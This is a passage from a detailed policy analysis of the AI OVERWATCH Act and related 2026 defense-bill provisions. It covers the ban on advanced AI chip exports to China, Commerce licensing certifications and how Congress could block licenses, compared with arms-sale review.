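The bill freezes the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood on January 1, 2026. Otherwise, BIS could change how it counts operations, lowering a chip's score enough to lift the ban without changing the thresholds.

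### How long the ban would last

The ban on restricted chips in S. 4456 and Mast's amendment has no end date. It also has no waiver, so the president could not exempt a particular sale, even by declaring that national security required it. Khawam notes that the president may, by contrast, waive the ban on arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism after notifying Congress and finding the sale essential to national security.

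The Senate cut the ban on Blackwell-class chips "from two years to 18 months" when it prepared its defense bill in July, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted (*Tech*, 2026).

However, the two-year figure probably refers to the 24 months during which BIS could not change the thresholds, since S. 4456 contains no two-year ban. If so, the Senate did more than shorten a ban by six months. An 18-month ban would expire automatically, whereas S. 4456 would keep chips above the thresholds banned after two years unless BIS went through the procedure for raising the thresholds.

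*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary from Senator Jim Banks' office, says the bill "affirms" Trump's policy against exporting the most advanced chips and "extends it for 18 months." The policy has no expiry date to extend, but Trump can abandon it whenever he likes. The bill would prevent him from doing so for 18 months.

If the president signed the defense bill in late December 2026 and an 18-month ban began immediately, it would expire in late June 2028, almost seven months before the end of Trump's term. Under S. 4456, BIS could not have raised the limits until late December 2028 at the earliest. The shorter ban could therefore give Trump another chance to offer China Blackwell chips, which would by then be at least one generation old. The final ban could last longer, since Faisal reported that it will run for "at least" 18 months.

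### A fixed ban or case-by-case review

Bans based on technical thresholds have so far become outdated in less time than the bill's two-year lock. BIS rewrote its 2022 limits after a year, and 18 months later the government decided to ban the H20 as well.

A fixed ban can also become pointlessly strict. If a Chinese chip exceeded a TPP of 21,000 while the ban was still in force, Nvidia would lose sales to a competitor with a similar product. Khawam estimates that the ban closes off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips come out.

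That estimate measures what Nvidia could earn if the government allowed the sales, which it currently doesn't. The ban would therefore cost Nvidia little until a president wanted to approve them. The ban would still be useful even if Huawei could make a few chips as good as Blackwell, because China is short of chips overall and Blackwell exports would add to its computing power.

The alternative is to drop the ban and let Congress review each sale, as Mast first proposed. Review adapts easily because lawmakers can consider the chip, the buyer and the state of Chinese industry at the time. But a sale goes ahead unless Congress acts, and to block one that the president wants, both chambers would normally need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through the procedure on which the bill is modeled, according to Khawam.

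Under a ban, the president would instead need a new law before selling a restricted chip, so opponents could stop the sale by keeping Congress from passing one. For Blackwell chips, this is a far stronger check than review. The administration reversed its policies on the H20 and H200 in 2025 without a vote in Congress, which suggests that the difference matters.

The case for a ban is weaker for new chips of modest power. Nobody has shown that a 2027 chip with a tenth of the H200's computing power is more dangerous than the H200 itself, which Commerce could still license. The bill accepts this odd result to keep manufacturers from designing around the ban, but it doesn't fully prevent this, because the ban wouldn't cover chip B. Adding a bandwidth limit for new chips would improve the ban more than extending its term would.

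S. 4456 keeps its ban from becoming outdated by letting officials adjust the thresholds, while the Senate defense bill lets its ban expire. Adjusting the thresholds keeps the strongest chips banned but relies on agencies that answer to the president. Letting the ban expire returns the decision to Congress, but if Congress does nothing, the whole ban ends whether or not the technology has changed. If the 18 months begin in December 2026, Congress's last chance to renew the ban in a regular defense bill before it lapsed would be the bill due at the end of 2027.

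## How the bill would change Commerce Department licensing

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Commerce Department could still license the H200 and other covered chips for China. But it would first have to certify to Congress that each sale met a list of conditions, and then wait at least 30 days. The current procedure involves only the executive branch.

### How an application moves today

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the procedure for licensing exports. A company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the Defense, State and Energy departments may review any application. If a department does not answer within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

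When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy. Its chair, a Commerce official, listens to the others and in most cases decides alone. A department that objects can appeal three times, each time to more senior officials:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
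| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (assistant secretaries) | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board (cabinet members) | 5 | 74 |
| Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

Some delays, such as checks on the buyer, don't count toward the 90 days, so a case can take longer. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) urges the president to finish a case within 30 days but does not require it. A company that BIS turns down can appeal within the Commerce Department but has little chance in court, because ECRA exempts licensing from most of the usual judicial review.

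This procedure lets the Pentagon delay a sale that Commerce favors, but everyone involved answers to the president. Trump announced the H200 policy, so a Pentagon official who appealed an H200 license to the president would be asking him to overrule his own decision.

### The steps the bill would add

S. 4456, the Senate bill, would require a license for any covered chip going to a country of concern or to a company based there. It would forbid general licenses, which approve a whole category of exports at once. BIS would have to judge each application, but one license could cover many shipments, so a license for 100,000 H200s would need only one notice to Congress.

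Suppose again that Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. BIS and the other departments would first settle the terms, as they do now. BIS would then send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The documents would have to list the number and type of chips, the buyer and all the license conditions. The original House bill required only the application, so lawmakers would see more of what BIS planned to approve under S. 4456.

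BIS could not approve the license for at least 30 days after that. A case that used the full 90 days of interagency review would therefore take at least 120 days.

The wait would double from 30 to 60 days for papers that BIS submits from July 10 to September 7, when Congress is usually away much of the time. If BIS submitted them on July 10, it could approve the license on September 8. If it submitted them a day earlier, it could approve the license on August 8, in the middle of the usual recess. BIS would have to wait until November 6 if it submitted the papers on September 7, but only until October 8 if it submitted them a day later.

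ECRA already requires 30 days' notice to Congress before certain exports to state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran. The bill would require similar notice for a much busier trade. If BIS approved all the roughly 100 extra applications a year it expected under the H200 rule, the two committees would get about two notices a week.

Mast's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives has the same steps but, unlike S. 4456, also provides for a joint resolution to block a license.

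### What Commerce would have to certify

S. 4456 would require four certifications for each license, and BIS would have to send Congress the analysis behind each one. The head of BIS would make the certifications "in coordination with" the departments on the Operating Committee. The bill does not specify whether one of those departments could block a certification by refusing to agree.

First, BIS would have to certify that the sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" for ensuring that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly.

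Inspections, customer lists and records of who used the chips could help show what the buyer does with them. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. But the certification covers everything the buyer does, not just what it does with American chips. A cloud company that ran a police surveillance system entirely on Huawei chips would fail the certification. No mechanism can ensure anything about the past, so BIS would have to rely on what the government already knows to certify the words "has not".

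The second certification is that the license will not harm the American defense industrial base, including the supply of covered chips to American buyers and of major components such as high-bandwidth memory. Under ECRA, the government must already refuse licenses that would have a "significant negative impact" on the defense industrial base. The bill drops the word "significant" and also covers supply to ordinary American customers.

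Delivery times and unfilled orders would be the best evidence, and in a shortage like that of 2026, they would count against almost any sale of newly made chips. The original House bill was stricter. It required BIS to certify that there was enough memory to meet "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers, which would have been impossible while SK Hynix, the largest maker, was sold out. But under S. 4456, BIS could argue that one sale is too small to affect supply.

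FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, says that American orders should come before China's. The bill itself would only require BIS to certify that Americans will not be worse off, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have given American orders priority.

Third, BIS would have to certify that the license will not harm America's lead over the buyer's country in "total nationally installed processing power capacity." A strict reading would rule out every sale, because any chip installed in China raises China's total. If the chip would have gone to an American data center instead, the sale also leaves the American total lower than it would otherwise be.

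It might rule out nothing if read loosely. By McGuire's figures, 50,000 H200s would equal about 0.15 percent of the computing power Nvidia was expected to produce in 2026, but about an eighth of what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce. BIS could cite the first comparison to call the sale trivial, although a critic could use the second to argue that it was large.

The bill does not specify which of these measures to use or set a threshold, and it has BIS judge each license separately. BIS could therefore find each of seventeen sales of this size too small to matter, even though together they would equal CNAS's estimate of the whole H200 allowance under the January rule.

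The last certification is that the license will not harm national security. An administration that believes chip sales give it leverage over China could easily sign this certification, which would be hard to disprove.

BIS would also have to send the committees a technical assessment of how the sale affects American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. These effects could conflict, since an H200 sale might raise Nvidia's share of the chip market while helping a Chinese developer catch up with American models. The director of national intelligence could add a separate assessment, so the committees might learn of a disagreement between the director and BIS that today would stay inside the administration.

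S. 4456 sets no penalty for a certification that turns out to be wrong, so the main risk to BIS would be angering the two committees. Under the H200 rule, an exporter that lies to BIS risks fines, and its officials risk prison.

### Whether Tencent could pass

In the first certification, BIS would have to state that the U.S. government has "no information indicating" that the buyer has supported, supports or will support those capabilities. Tencent is a good test of this requirement, because one part of the government calls it a Chinese military company and another has approved its purchases.

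The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. BIS could argue that the listing does not prove military support. The law behind the list covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, as well as "military-civil fusion" contributors. A company can count as a contributor because it works with China's industry ministry or has offices in a particular industrial zone, even if it has never supplied the military.

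That argument is incomplete because the bill also covers surveillance and indirect support. In a 2020 executive order against WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, Trump said the app gave the Communist Party a way to monitor Chinese citizens visiting the United States. President Biden later revoked the order, but the government still has the information behind it. Under the bill's "no information indicating" standard, one credible intelligence report would be enough to disqualify a buyer.

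Commerce's lawyers could make a better argument from the bill's structure. If a country requires its companies to help the military or the security services, as China does, the bill requires BIS to explain how the license conditions address that threat. Congress would have no reason to require this explanation if every large Chinese company were already disqualified. The lawyers could conclude that "information" must mean solid evidence of substantial support.

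Even so, BIS probably could not certify Tencent without contradicting the Pentagon, which would have to take part in the certification. The administration could avoid this conflict by taking Tencent off the list. It could also adopt the narrow reading and wait for Congress to object, since a court would be unlikely to hear the case.

Alibaba and any cloud company that serves Chinese police or intelligence agencies would face the same problem. A foreign carmaker's research center in Shanghai would have a much better chance of getting a license. If officials applied S. 4456 as written, it would be close to a ban for China's largest cloud companies.

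### The certifications in the July version

In July 2026 the Senate put a different version into its defense bill. According to the summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Commerce would have to certify that exports will not

- undermine American supply or divert global foundry capacity,
- violate existing controls on users and uses, or
- facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties.

The second of these would change the result for Tencent. BIS has already approved chips for Tencent under its existing controls, which do not bar companies on the Pentagon's list, so Commerce could certify another sale to Tencent unless it learned of a forbidden use.

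The supply certification explicitly mentions foundry capacity, unlike the one in S. 4456, which would make it harder for BIS to overlook a Chinese order that takes up production lines at TSMC. The new certification on remote access deals with customers who use the chips over the internet, though its effect depends on who counts as "unauthorized."

The summary does not mention America's lead in computing power or a general certification on national security. It lists only key provisions, so the July text may still include both. If the July text omits them, Commerce would no longer have to make the certification that, read strictly, rules out every sale.

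### Whether the bill codifies the H200 rule

Banks's office says the bill works by "codifying the Trump Administration's current export controls" in the H200 rule. To codify a rule is to write it into law, so that the agency can no longer change it alone. This table compares the two, with the July version described as in Banks's summary:

| Condition | H200 rule | S. 4456 | July Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
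| Who attests | Mainly the exporter | BIS | Commerce |
| American supply | No delay to American orders | No harm to availability, including memory | No harm to American supply |
| Foundry capacity | None taken from American users | Not named | None diverted |
| Volume | At most half of American shipments | No fixed cap | No cap mentioned |
| Buyer | No forbidden military use or blacklisted party | No support for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities | No breach of existing controls |
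| Remote access | Buyer screens customers; exporter lists certain users | Not named | No unauthorized access |
| Testing | Independent laboratory in the United States | None | None mentioned |
| Stronger chips | Presumption of denial | Ban | Ban for 18 months |
| Notice to Congress | None | 30 or 60 days | Certification before approval |

The claim is mostly wrong for S. 4456. The bill's conditions on buyers are far stricter than the rule's, but it omits the rule's most concrete safeguards, the volume cap and the laboratory test. The claim is more accurate for the July version, whose certifications on supply, foundries and users resemble conditions in the rule, although neither the cap nor the test appears in the summary of that version.

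Neither S. 4456 nor Mast's amendment would repeal the H200 rule, so the rule's conditions would at first apply alongside the new ones. BIS could use the rule's conditions, such as the list of remote users, as evidence for its certifications. But BIS could later drop the cap and the test, because the bill would not make them law. Dropping the test would also weaken the 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing.

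S. 4456 does codify the rule's TPP limit of 21,000, and makes it stricter.

### Ending old licenses and refusing new ones

On the day it became law, S. 4456 would cancel every existing license for covered chips going to a country of concern or to a company based there. The bill would also cancel licenses for the weaker H20 and for the Chinese offices of American companies. It makes no exception for goods already in transit.

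The bill treats Hong Kong as part of China and requires a license for transfers within a country as well as exports to it. This matters most for the H200s in Hong Kong, reportedly about 600,000 of them. If Nvidia or its distributors still own most of these chips, as seems likely, they would need a new license to sell them to Tencent or ByteDance. It is less clear whether a Chinese company would need a license to move chips it has already bought. If it only moved them from its warehouse in Hong Kong to its own data center in Shenzhen, it could argue that it had not transferred them to anyone.

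BIS would also have to refuse every new application for a covered chip within one business day. This requirement would last until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." Normally, BIS tells a company why it intends to refuse an application and gives the applicant 20 days to respond.

The commerce secretary would write the strategy with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the White House science office, in coordination with the director of national intelligence. The strategy would have to recommend policy changes and assess how chip exports affect Chinese military and intelligence capabilities. It would also have to compare Chinese chip production with U.S. and allied production, and estimate what China could do in AI with only its own chips and chipmaking equipment.

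The strategy must include a finding on whether China would cut back its own chip program if it could buy American chips. That question is central to the argument over H200 sales, and David Sacks's case for selling suggests that China might. The original House bill assigned the question to the director of national intelligence, but S. 4456 assigns it to the group led by Commerce, the department that approves the sales. S. 4456 also requires the estimate of China's capabilities only "to the extent feasible."

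The bill sets no deadline for the strategy and does not require Congress to approve it. An administration that wanted to resume sales could have the strategy ready on the day the president signed the bill. If the president signed it on December 21, 2026, the freeze would end on January 4, 2027. Nvidia could apply that day, and BIS could issue a license as early as February 3 if it sent its papers to Congress immediately. If the interagency review took its full 90 days, the license could come on May 4.

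The freeze appears meant to make the administration explain its policy before allowing more chip sales, but its length would depend almost entirely on the president. An administration that opposed the sales could prolong the freeze indefinitely by never sending the strategy, which would amount to a ban on the H200 as well as on stronger chips. Congress could not lift the freeze without passing another law.

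### Who could see the license data

ECRA generally forbids BIS to publish license applications, because they contain business secrets such as prices and customers. Congressional committees responsible for export controls can get the applications if their chairman or ranking minority member asks. A committee may not disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that keeping it secret is against the national interest.

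Mast used ECRA to publish the licensing records on November 19, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The 879,000 that BIS approved were about a quarter of that total. Some applications for the rest may have been pending rather than refused. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to make some sales through possible fronts for chip smugglers, and it calls the release the most detailed in ECRA's history. The announcement cites Mast's authority as chairman and does not mention a committee vote.

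The bill would give the two committees this kind of information before each approval, without their having to ask. Had it been law, they could have questioned an intermediary while BIS could still refuse the license. Instead, in November they were looking at approvals at least six months old.

S. 4456 does not change ECRA's limits on publication, so the committees would know more than they could tell the public. Because joint resolutions are public, Mast's amendment lets them reveal only the number and type of chips and the buyer's name. A resolution to stop a sale of 50,000 H200s to Tencent, for example, could not give the price or the license conditions, so lawmakers might have trouble explaining in public why those conditions were too weak.

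### The exemption for trusted American companies

S. 4456 would loosen controls on chips going to most other countries. An American company that BIS had approved as a "trusted United States person" could send covered chips abroad without the licenses that two sections of the export rules now require, as long as the company or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. The chips could not go to Hong Kong, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including mainland China.

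Under this exemption, approved companies would not need those licenses, even for exports to countries that are not allies, such as Saudi Arabia. The exemption is therefore broader than the fast track for exports to allies that FDD Action describes. It also covers Blackwell chips, because the bill defines restricted chips as a subset of covered ones.

To win approval, a company would have to meet security standards, screen its customers and pass a yearly audit or attest that it complies. It could not place more than half of its total computing power outside the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could together hold at most 10 percent of the company. The original House bill seemed to apply the 10 percent limit to each owner separately, so several Chinese investors could have held 9 percent each. These terms suit large American cloud companies, which have most of their data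 centers at home, but would exclude a startup whose only data center was in Norway.

BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the regulations. In them, it would have to decide whether a trusted company could rent its overseas chips to Chinese customers. S. 4456 requires "robust" customer checks and rules on remote access but does not forbid such rentals.

The exemption could also conflict with BIS's November 2026 rule, which restricts those rentals and adds license requirements for five countries. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The sponsors of S. 4456 wrote their exemption more than six months before the rule was issued. If the new license requirements fall under either of the two sections named in the bill, trusted companies would be exempt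 from them.

### What remains in the defense bill

Congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill by December 4, 2026. Banks's summary from July and Faisal's report from December are the best guides to its contents:

| Provision of S. 4456 | Banks's summary, July | Faisal's report, December |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the strongest chips | Yes, for 18 months | Yes, for at least 18 months |
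| Review by Congress | Certification before approval | 30 days to block a license |
| Certifications | Yes, in changed form | Not mentioned |
| No general licenses | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Victory Strategy | Yes | Not mentioned |
| End of existing licenses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Freeze on new licenses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exemption for trusted companies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

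Both also describe measures on remote access, which S. 4456 does not apply to Chinese buyers.

Negotiators may not have removed the provisions missing from the table, because a short summary can leave out provisions that are in the bill. FDD Action's summary of S. 4456 also omits the end of existing licenses and the freeze, and S. 4456 contains both.

They are still the first provisions to look for when the text comes out. If negotiators kept them, the H200s in Hong Kong would probably need new licenses, and BIS could grant none until the administration delivered its strategy. If negotiators dropped them, the existing licenses would stay valid, and Nvidia could sell those chips without congressional review as soon as Beijing allowed them in.

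## How Congress could block a license

To stop a license that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has proposed, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution of disapproval, a law that forbids one particular export. Under the Constitution, both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. The license would come from the president's own administration, so he would probably veto the resolution. An override would need two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

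The versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ a good deal on how Congress could block a license. H.R. 6875, as Mast introduced it in December 2025, gave Congress the quickest way to pass a resolution blocking one. S. 4456, the Senate bill, does not mention such a resolution.

### A resolution's 30 days

Under the original bill, BIS could not issue the license if Congress enacted a resolution "prior to the date that is 30 days after" the two committees received the certification. The resolution would therefore have to become law by day 29, which means that by then Congress would have to pass it and the president would have to sign it, let his time to act run out, or lose an override vote.

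The bill put these resolutions on a fast track, with special rules that make it harder to delay a vote. For the Senate, it borrowed the rules in section 601(b) of a 1976 arms export law. If a committee has not sent a resolution to the floor within ten days of its introduction, a senator who supports it can move to take it out of the committee. The rules limit debate to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster, and a simple majority can pass the resolution.

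The House rules were weaker because they let the House Foreign Affairs Committee block a resolution by not acting on it. A motion to take up a resolution would be "highly privileged," which puts it ahead of most other business, but only after the committee had sent the resolution to the floor.

Suppose BIS tells Congress on Monday, April 12, 2027, that it plans to license 50,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company. The Senate committee sits on the resolution for as long as it can, while the House committee cooperates. This is the latest schedule on which Congress could still be sure of having time to override a veto:

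| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, April 12 | Both committees receive the certification |
| 1 | Tuesday, April 13 | Members introduce the resolution in both chambers |
| 11 | Friday, April 23 | The Senate committee's ten days run out |
| 15 | Tuesday, April 27 | The Senate passes the resolution |
| 16 | Wednesday, April 28 | The House passes it and Congress sends it to the president |
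| 28 | Monday, May 10 | The president vetoes it on his last possible day |
| 29 | Tuesday, May 11 | Both chambers override the veto |
| 30 | Wednesday, May 12 | BIS could have issued the license |

The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a measure. That is 11 or 12 calendar days, about 40 percent of the time available. In this example, the Senate committee takes another ten days, which leaves the two chambers three working days to pass the resolution.

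If Congress sent the resolution to the president on April 29, he could wait until May 11 to veto it, and both chambers would have to vote to override him that same day. If Congress sent it on April 30, he could wait until May 12, when BIS could already issue the license.

A cooperative Senate committee would ease the schedule by giving Congress about two weeks for its first two votes. But even this schedule assumes that somebody drafts a resolution within a day of seeing the license, that neither chamber is in recess, and that both can hold an override vote on one day's notice.

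Even a successful resolution would stop only one sale, because it forbids "the proposed export." Nothing in the bill keeps Nvidia from applying again to sell the same buyer 45,000 chips instead of 50,000, and Congress would then have to start over to block that sale.

### After day 30

Congress could still block a license after the deadline by passing a law. A resolution enacted on day 45 would not trigger the bill's automatic bar on the license, but Congress could word it to revoke the license and forbid any shipments that had not yet left. Congress can likewise stop an arms sale by law until the weapons are delivered. The Senate has also voted on arms resolutions after the review period ended, including November 2024 votes on resolutions against sales to Israel that the State Department had announced in August.

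Chips can start leaving on day 30, so the effect of a law passed after that would depend on how fast they shipped. In 2026, deliveries lagged so far behind approvals that a law passed that summer could have kept most of the licensed chips from their buyers. To do so, it would have had to cover the H200s already in Hong Kong, where American officials have much less power to enforce it.

The president could veto a bill passed after the deadline just as he could veto one passed before it. Congress can make a veto less likely by putting the ban into a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defense bill or a spending bill. He would then have to veto the whole bill to save one chip sale. But Congress passes these bills only a few times a year, so they are better suited to changing the general rules for chip sales than to stopping a particular license.

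### How the versions differ

| Text | Wait before approval | Joint resolution | Fast track |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | 30 days | Yes | Yes, though weaker in the House |
| Committee version, January 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Yes, according to Khawam | Khawam mentions none |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | No | No |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Yes, with limits on its contents | No |
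| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | Not in Banks's summary | Not in Banks's summary | Not in Banks's summary |
| Final defense bill | Reportedly 30 days | Reportedly some power to block | Unknown |

Mast's June amendment in the U.S. House still lets Congress block a license by joint resolution, but it provides no fast track. In the Senate, a committee chairman could therefore hold a resolution indefinitely, the majority leader could decline to schedule a vote, and opponents could filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end. In the House, 218 members can normally sign a petition to force a measure out of committee, but only after the measure has been in committee for 30 legislative days. Only days when the House is in session count, so the review period would end before a petition could take effect.

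The filibuster is the smallest of these obstacles, because a resolution that could survive a veto would have at least 67 votes in a full Senate, more than enough to end debate. Without a fast track, supporters lose time and the ability to force a vote that the chamber's leaders would prefer to avoid.

Without the fast track, the resolution clause adds little, because Congress could pass the same resolution without the clause. In that respect, Mast's amendment is close to the Senate's S. 4456, which requires only notice and a waiting period. Under either text, lawmakers would have a month to try to pass a law through the ordinary process.

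The June amendment keeps the price and the license conditions out of a resolution, but it also seems to let members name the buyer and the number of chips, which they would otherwise know only in confidence. Any member who learned of a sale through the committee could make it public by introducing a resolution, even one with no chance of passing. S. 4456 has no such provision, so a senator who wanted to do the same would have to worry about the secrecy rules in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

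The amendment also appears to contain a drafting mistake. The longer summer wait applies only to BIS's approval of the license. It doesn't change the deadline for a resolution, which is in a different paragraph, so Congress would still have to enact one within the first 30 days.

For example, if BIS gave notice on July 30, 2027, it could not approve the license until September 28, but Congress would have to enact its resolution by August 28. Most members would normally have been away for weeks by then. They would return in September with about three weeks left before BIS could approve the sale, but too late to block it by resolution. They could still pass an ordinary law, which would be about as hard as passing a resolution because the amendment has no fast track. The mistake would matter more if negotiators restored the fast track and tied it to the same deadline. Applying the 60-day period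 to both paragraphs would fix it.

The fast track disappeared between December and June. Khawam writes that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January let Congress pass a joint resolution during the waiting period. He doesn't mention a fast track, and the other features he describes, including the longer wait in summer, match Mast's June text. The January version therefore probably had no fast track either.

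Nobody involved has publicly explained why the fast track was removed. The administration may have wanted it gone. Roll Call's *chip export bill advances in house foreign affairs* (2026) quotes Mast as saying that he based the January version partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. A more ordinary explanation is that removing it avoided delay. A fast track changes House and Senate procedures, and the committees in charge of those procedures often want a say, which can slow a bill down.

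Reports on the defense bill leave unclear what power Congress would have over licenses. Faisal writes that the bill would give lawmakers a "30-day window to block licences." That could mean a resolution with or without a fast track, or even just the waiting period in S. 4456, since Congress can try to pass a law during any wait. The July summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks mentions certifications to Congress but no resolution. If negotiators kept the Senate's approach, "block" is too strong a word. Readers can check the final text by searching for "joint resolution," and then for "601(b)" and "highly privileged," the phrases that created the fast track in the original bill.

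### The record on arms sales

Mast modeled the review on the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) of 1976. Under that law, the administration must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a large arms sale, or 15 days if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other allies. Congress can block the sale by joint resolution. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, and none has stopped a sale.

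Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when President Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. Both chambers passed a resolution to block the sale about a month after he formally proposed it, and Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of two-thirds. Reagan had removed the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package to win that vote, so the resolution changed what Saudi Arabia received even though it failed.

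The best-known recent attempt came in 2019. On May 24 the first Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran, which under the AECA let it skip congressional review of 22 arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. On June 20 the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 sales, and on July 17 the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed the three on July 24, and five days later the Senate failed to override him, with no more than 46 votes for any override.

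Even with a fast track in the Senate, Congress took 54 days from the emergency declaration to pass the first resolutions through both chambers, and 66 days to reach the override votes. On the same schedule, a resolution against a chip license would reach the president more than three weeks after BIS could have issued the license.

Formal votes are a poor measure of Congress's influence over arms sales, because most of the bargaining happens earlier and in private. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, explains that the department usually tells the committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before it sends formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into the buyer and the reasons for the sale. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can then place a "hold" on the sale. A 2020 inspector general's report found that the department "generally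 will not formally notify" Congress of a sale while a hold is in place.

No law requires the department to respect a hold. It usually does, because a public fight could damage relations with the buyer and Congress might write stricter rules if ignored. After the 2019 emergency, members of both parties threatened to take away the president's power to skip the review. Holds also benefit Congress by letting it influence a sale without a vote.

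The sales most likely to provoke a successful resolution may therefore never reach the formal stage. The administration can change or drop them during the private review, and those that remain are mostly sales it has decided to make whatever Congress thinks. So even if holds worked well, one would expect a record of zero in about 300. It is hard to know how well holds work because the process is confidential and nobody publishes a list of abandoned sales.

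Holds work only if the administration cooperates. In February 2025, the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Congress could then respond only with resolutions of disapproval. When Senator Bernie Sanders forced votes on two of them in April, each got 15 votes.

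### What would carry over to chips

Under the bill, an administration that wanted to sell H200s over Congress's objections would still have to notify Congress and wait. The bill is stricter than the AECA in one respect. Neither the original version nor Mast's amendment has an emergency exception, so a president could not bypass congressional review by declaring an emergency, as Trump did in 2019. Khawam considers the exception unnecessary for the strongest chips because he can think of no plausible emergency that would require selling them to China, Russia or Iran. No plausible emergency would require selling H200s to those countries either.

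Holds are much less likely to carry over to chip licenses. The State Department has consulted Congress on arms sales since 1976, but BIS has no comparable custom. The bill would not create one, and Khawam thinks it shouldn't, because the private review works only when both sides want it to. He doubts that they would, since the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with its purpose. The 2025 sale to Israel supports his view. The administration ignored a hold on that sale despite almost 50 years of custom, so it would have little reason to respect one in a new system that it never wanted.

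Congress would also find the 30 days harder to use without a private review beforehand. Staff who have known about an arms sale for a month can have a resolution ready on the day of the formal notice. With chips, they might first learn of a license that day, and on the April 2027 schedule they would need to introduce a resolution the next day. Khawam fears that Congress would have to choose between letting through sales it hasn't had time to examine and blocking them on incomplete information.

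The committees could partly solve this by using their right under ECRA to request license applications. That right seems to cover pending applications, so a committee could ask every month for all those involving chips for China. Since the interagency review can take up to 90 days, staff might learn of a sale two or three months before the formal notice. BIS could still ignore their objections, but staff would have time to investigate the buyer and draft a resolution. The detail in the formal notice would also make the committees less dependent on private briefings than they are with arms sales.

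Congress would have some ways to press BIS to address its concerns. The Senate Banking Committee, which would receive the notices, also considers the president's nominee to run BIS and could delay the nomination until the bureau answered its questions. Lawmakers could also threaten a stricter law. In December 2025, Meeks introduced a bill that would ban H200 sales to countries of concern, though the committee had not taken it up as of Roll Call's January report. Such a threat is more credible now that lawmakers are close to adding chip limits to the defense bill.

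Publicity would work differently for chip sales than for arms sales. The government usually announces large arms sales when it notifies Congress, and the buyer is usually a friendly government that wants to avoid a scandal. Chip notices would go confidentially to two committees. The buyers would be Chinese companies, whose government already limits how many H200s they can import, so criticism in Congress might only give Beijing another reason to favor Chinese chips.

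Nvidia may be easier to influence because it depends on American officials and investors. It might not apply for a license to sell to Tencent if it expected lawmakers to name Tencent in a resolution. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026 amid heavy public scrutiny, but Beijing was refusing most of the chips anyway, so the halt is only weak evidence that public pressure works.

Khawam argues that formal review at least makes the administration spend political capital on every controversial sale, but that depends on whether someone can make the dispute public. Under S. 4456, BIS could send its papers to the committees, wait a month and issue the license without any member having to vote. Under the original bill, one senator could have brought a resolution to the floor and made every colleague take a position on selling chips to a particular Chinese company. The resolution would probably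 still fail, but a close vote might lead the administration to reduce the sale or change the buyer, as the vote count in 1986 led Reagan to give up the Stingers.

Restoring the Senate fast track would therefore help Congress more than a longer waiting period. The main drawback would be the floor time it required. If senators forced a full debate on 100 licenses a year, about the number of extra applications that BIS expected, the debates could take up to 1,000 hours. They would probably choose only a few of the largest or most troubling sales, since members have introduced an average of only about six arms resolutions a year since 1976.

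## How far Congress can bind the president on exports

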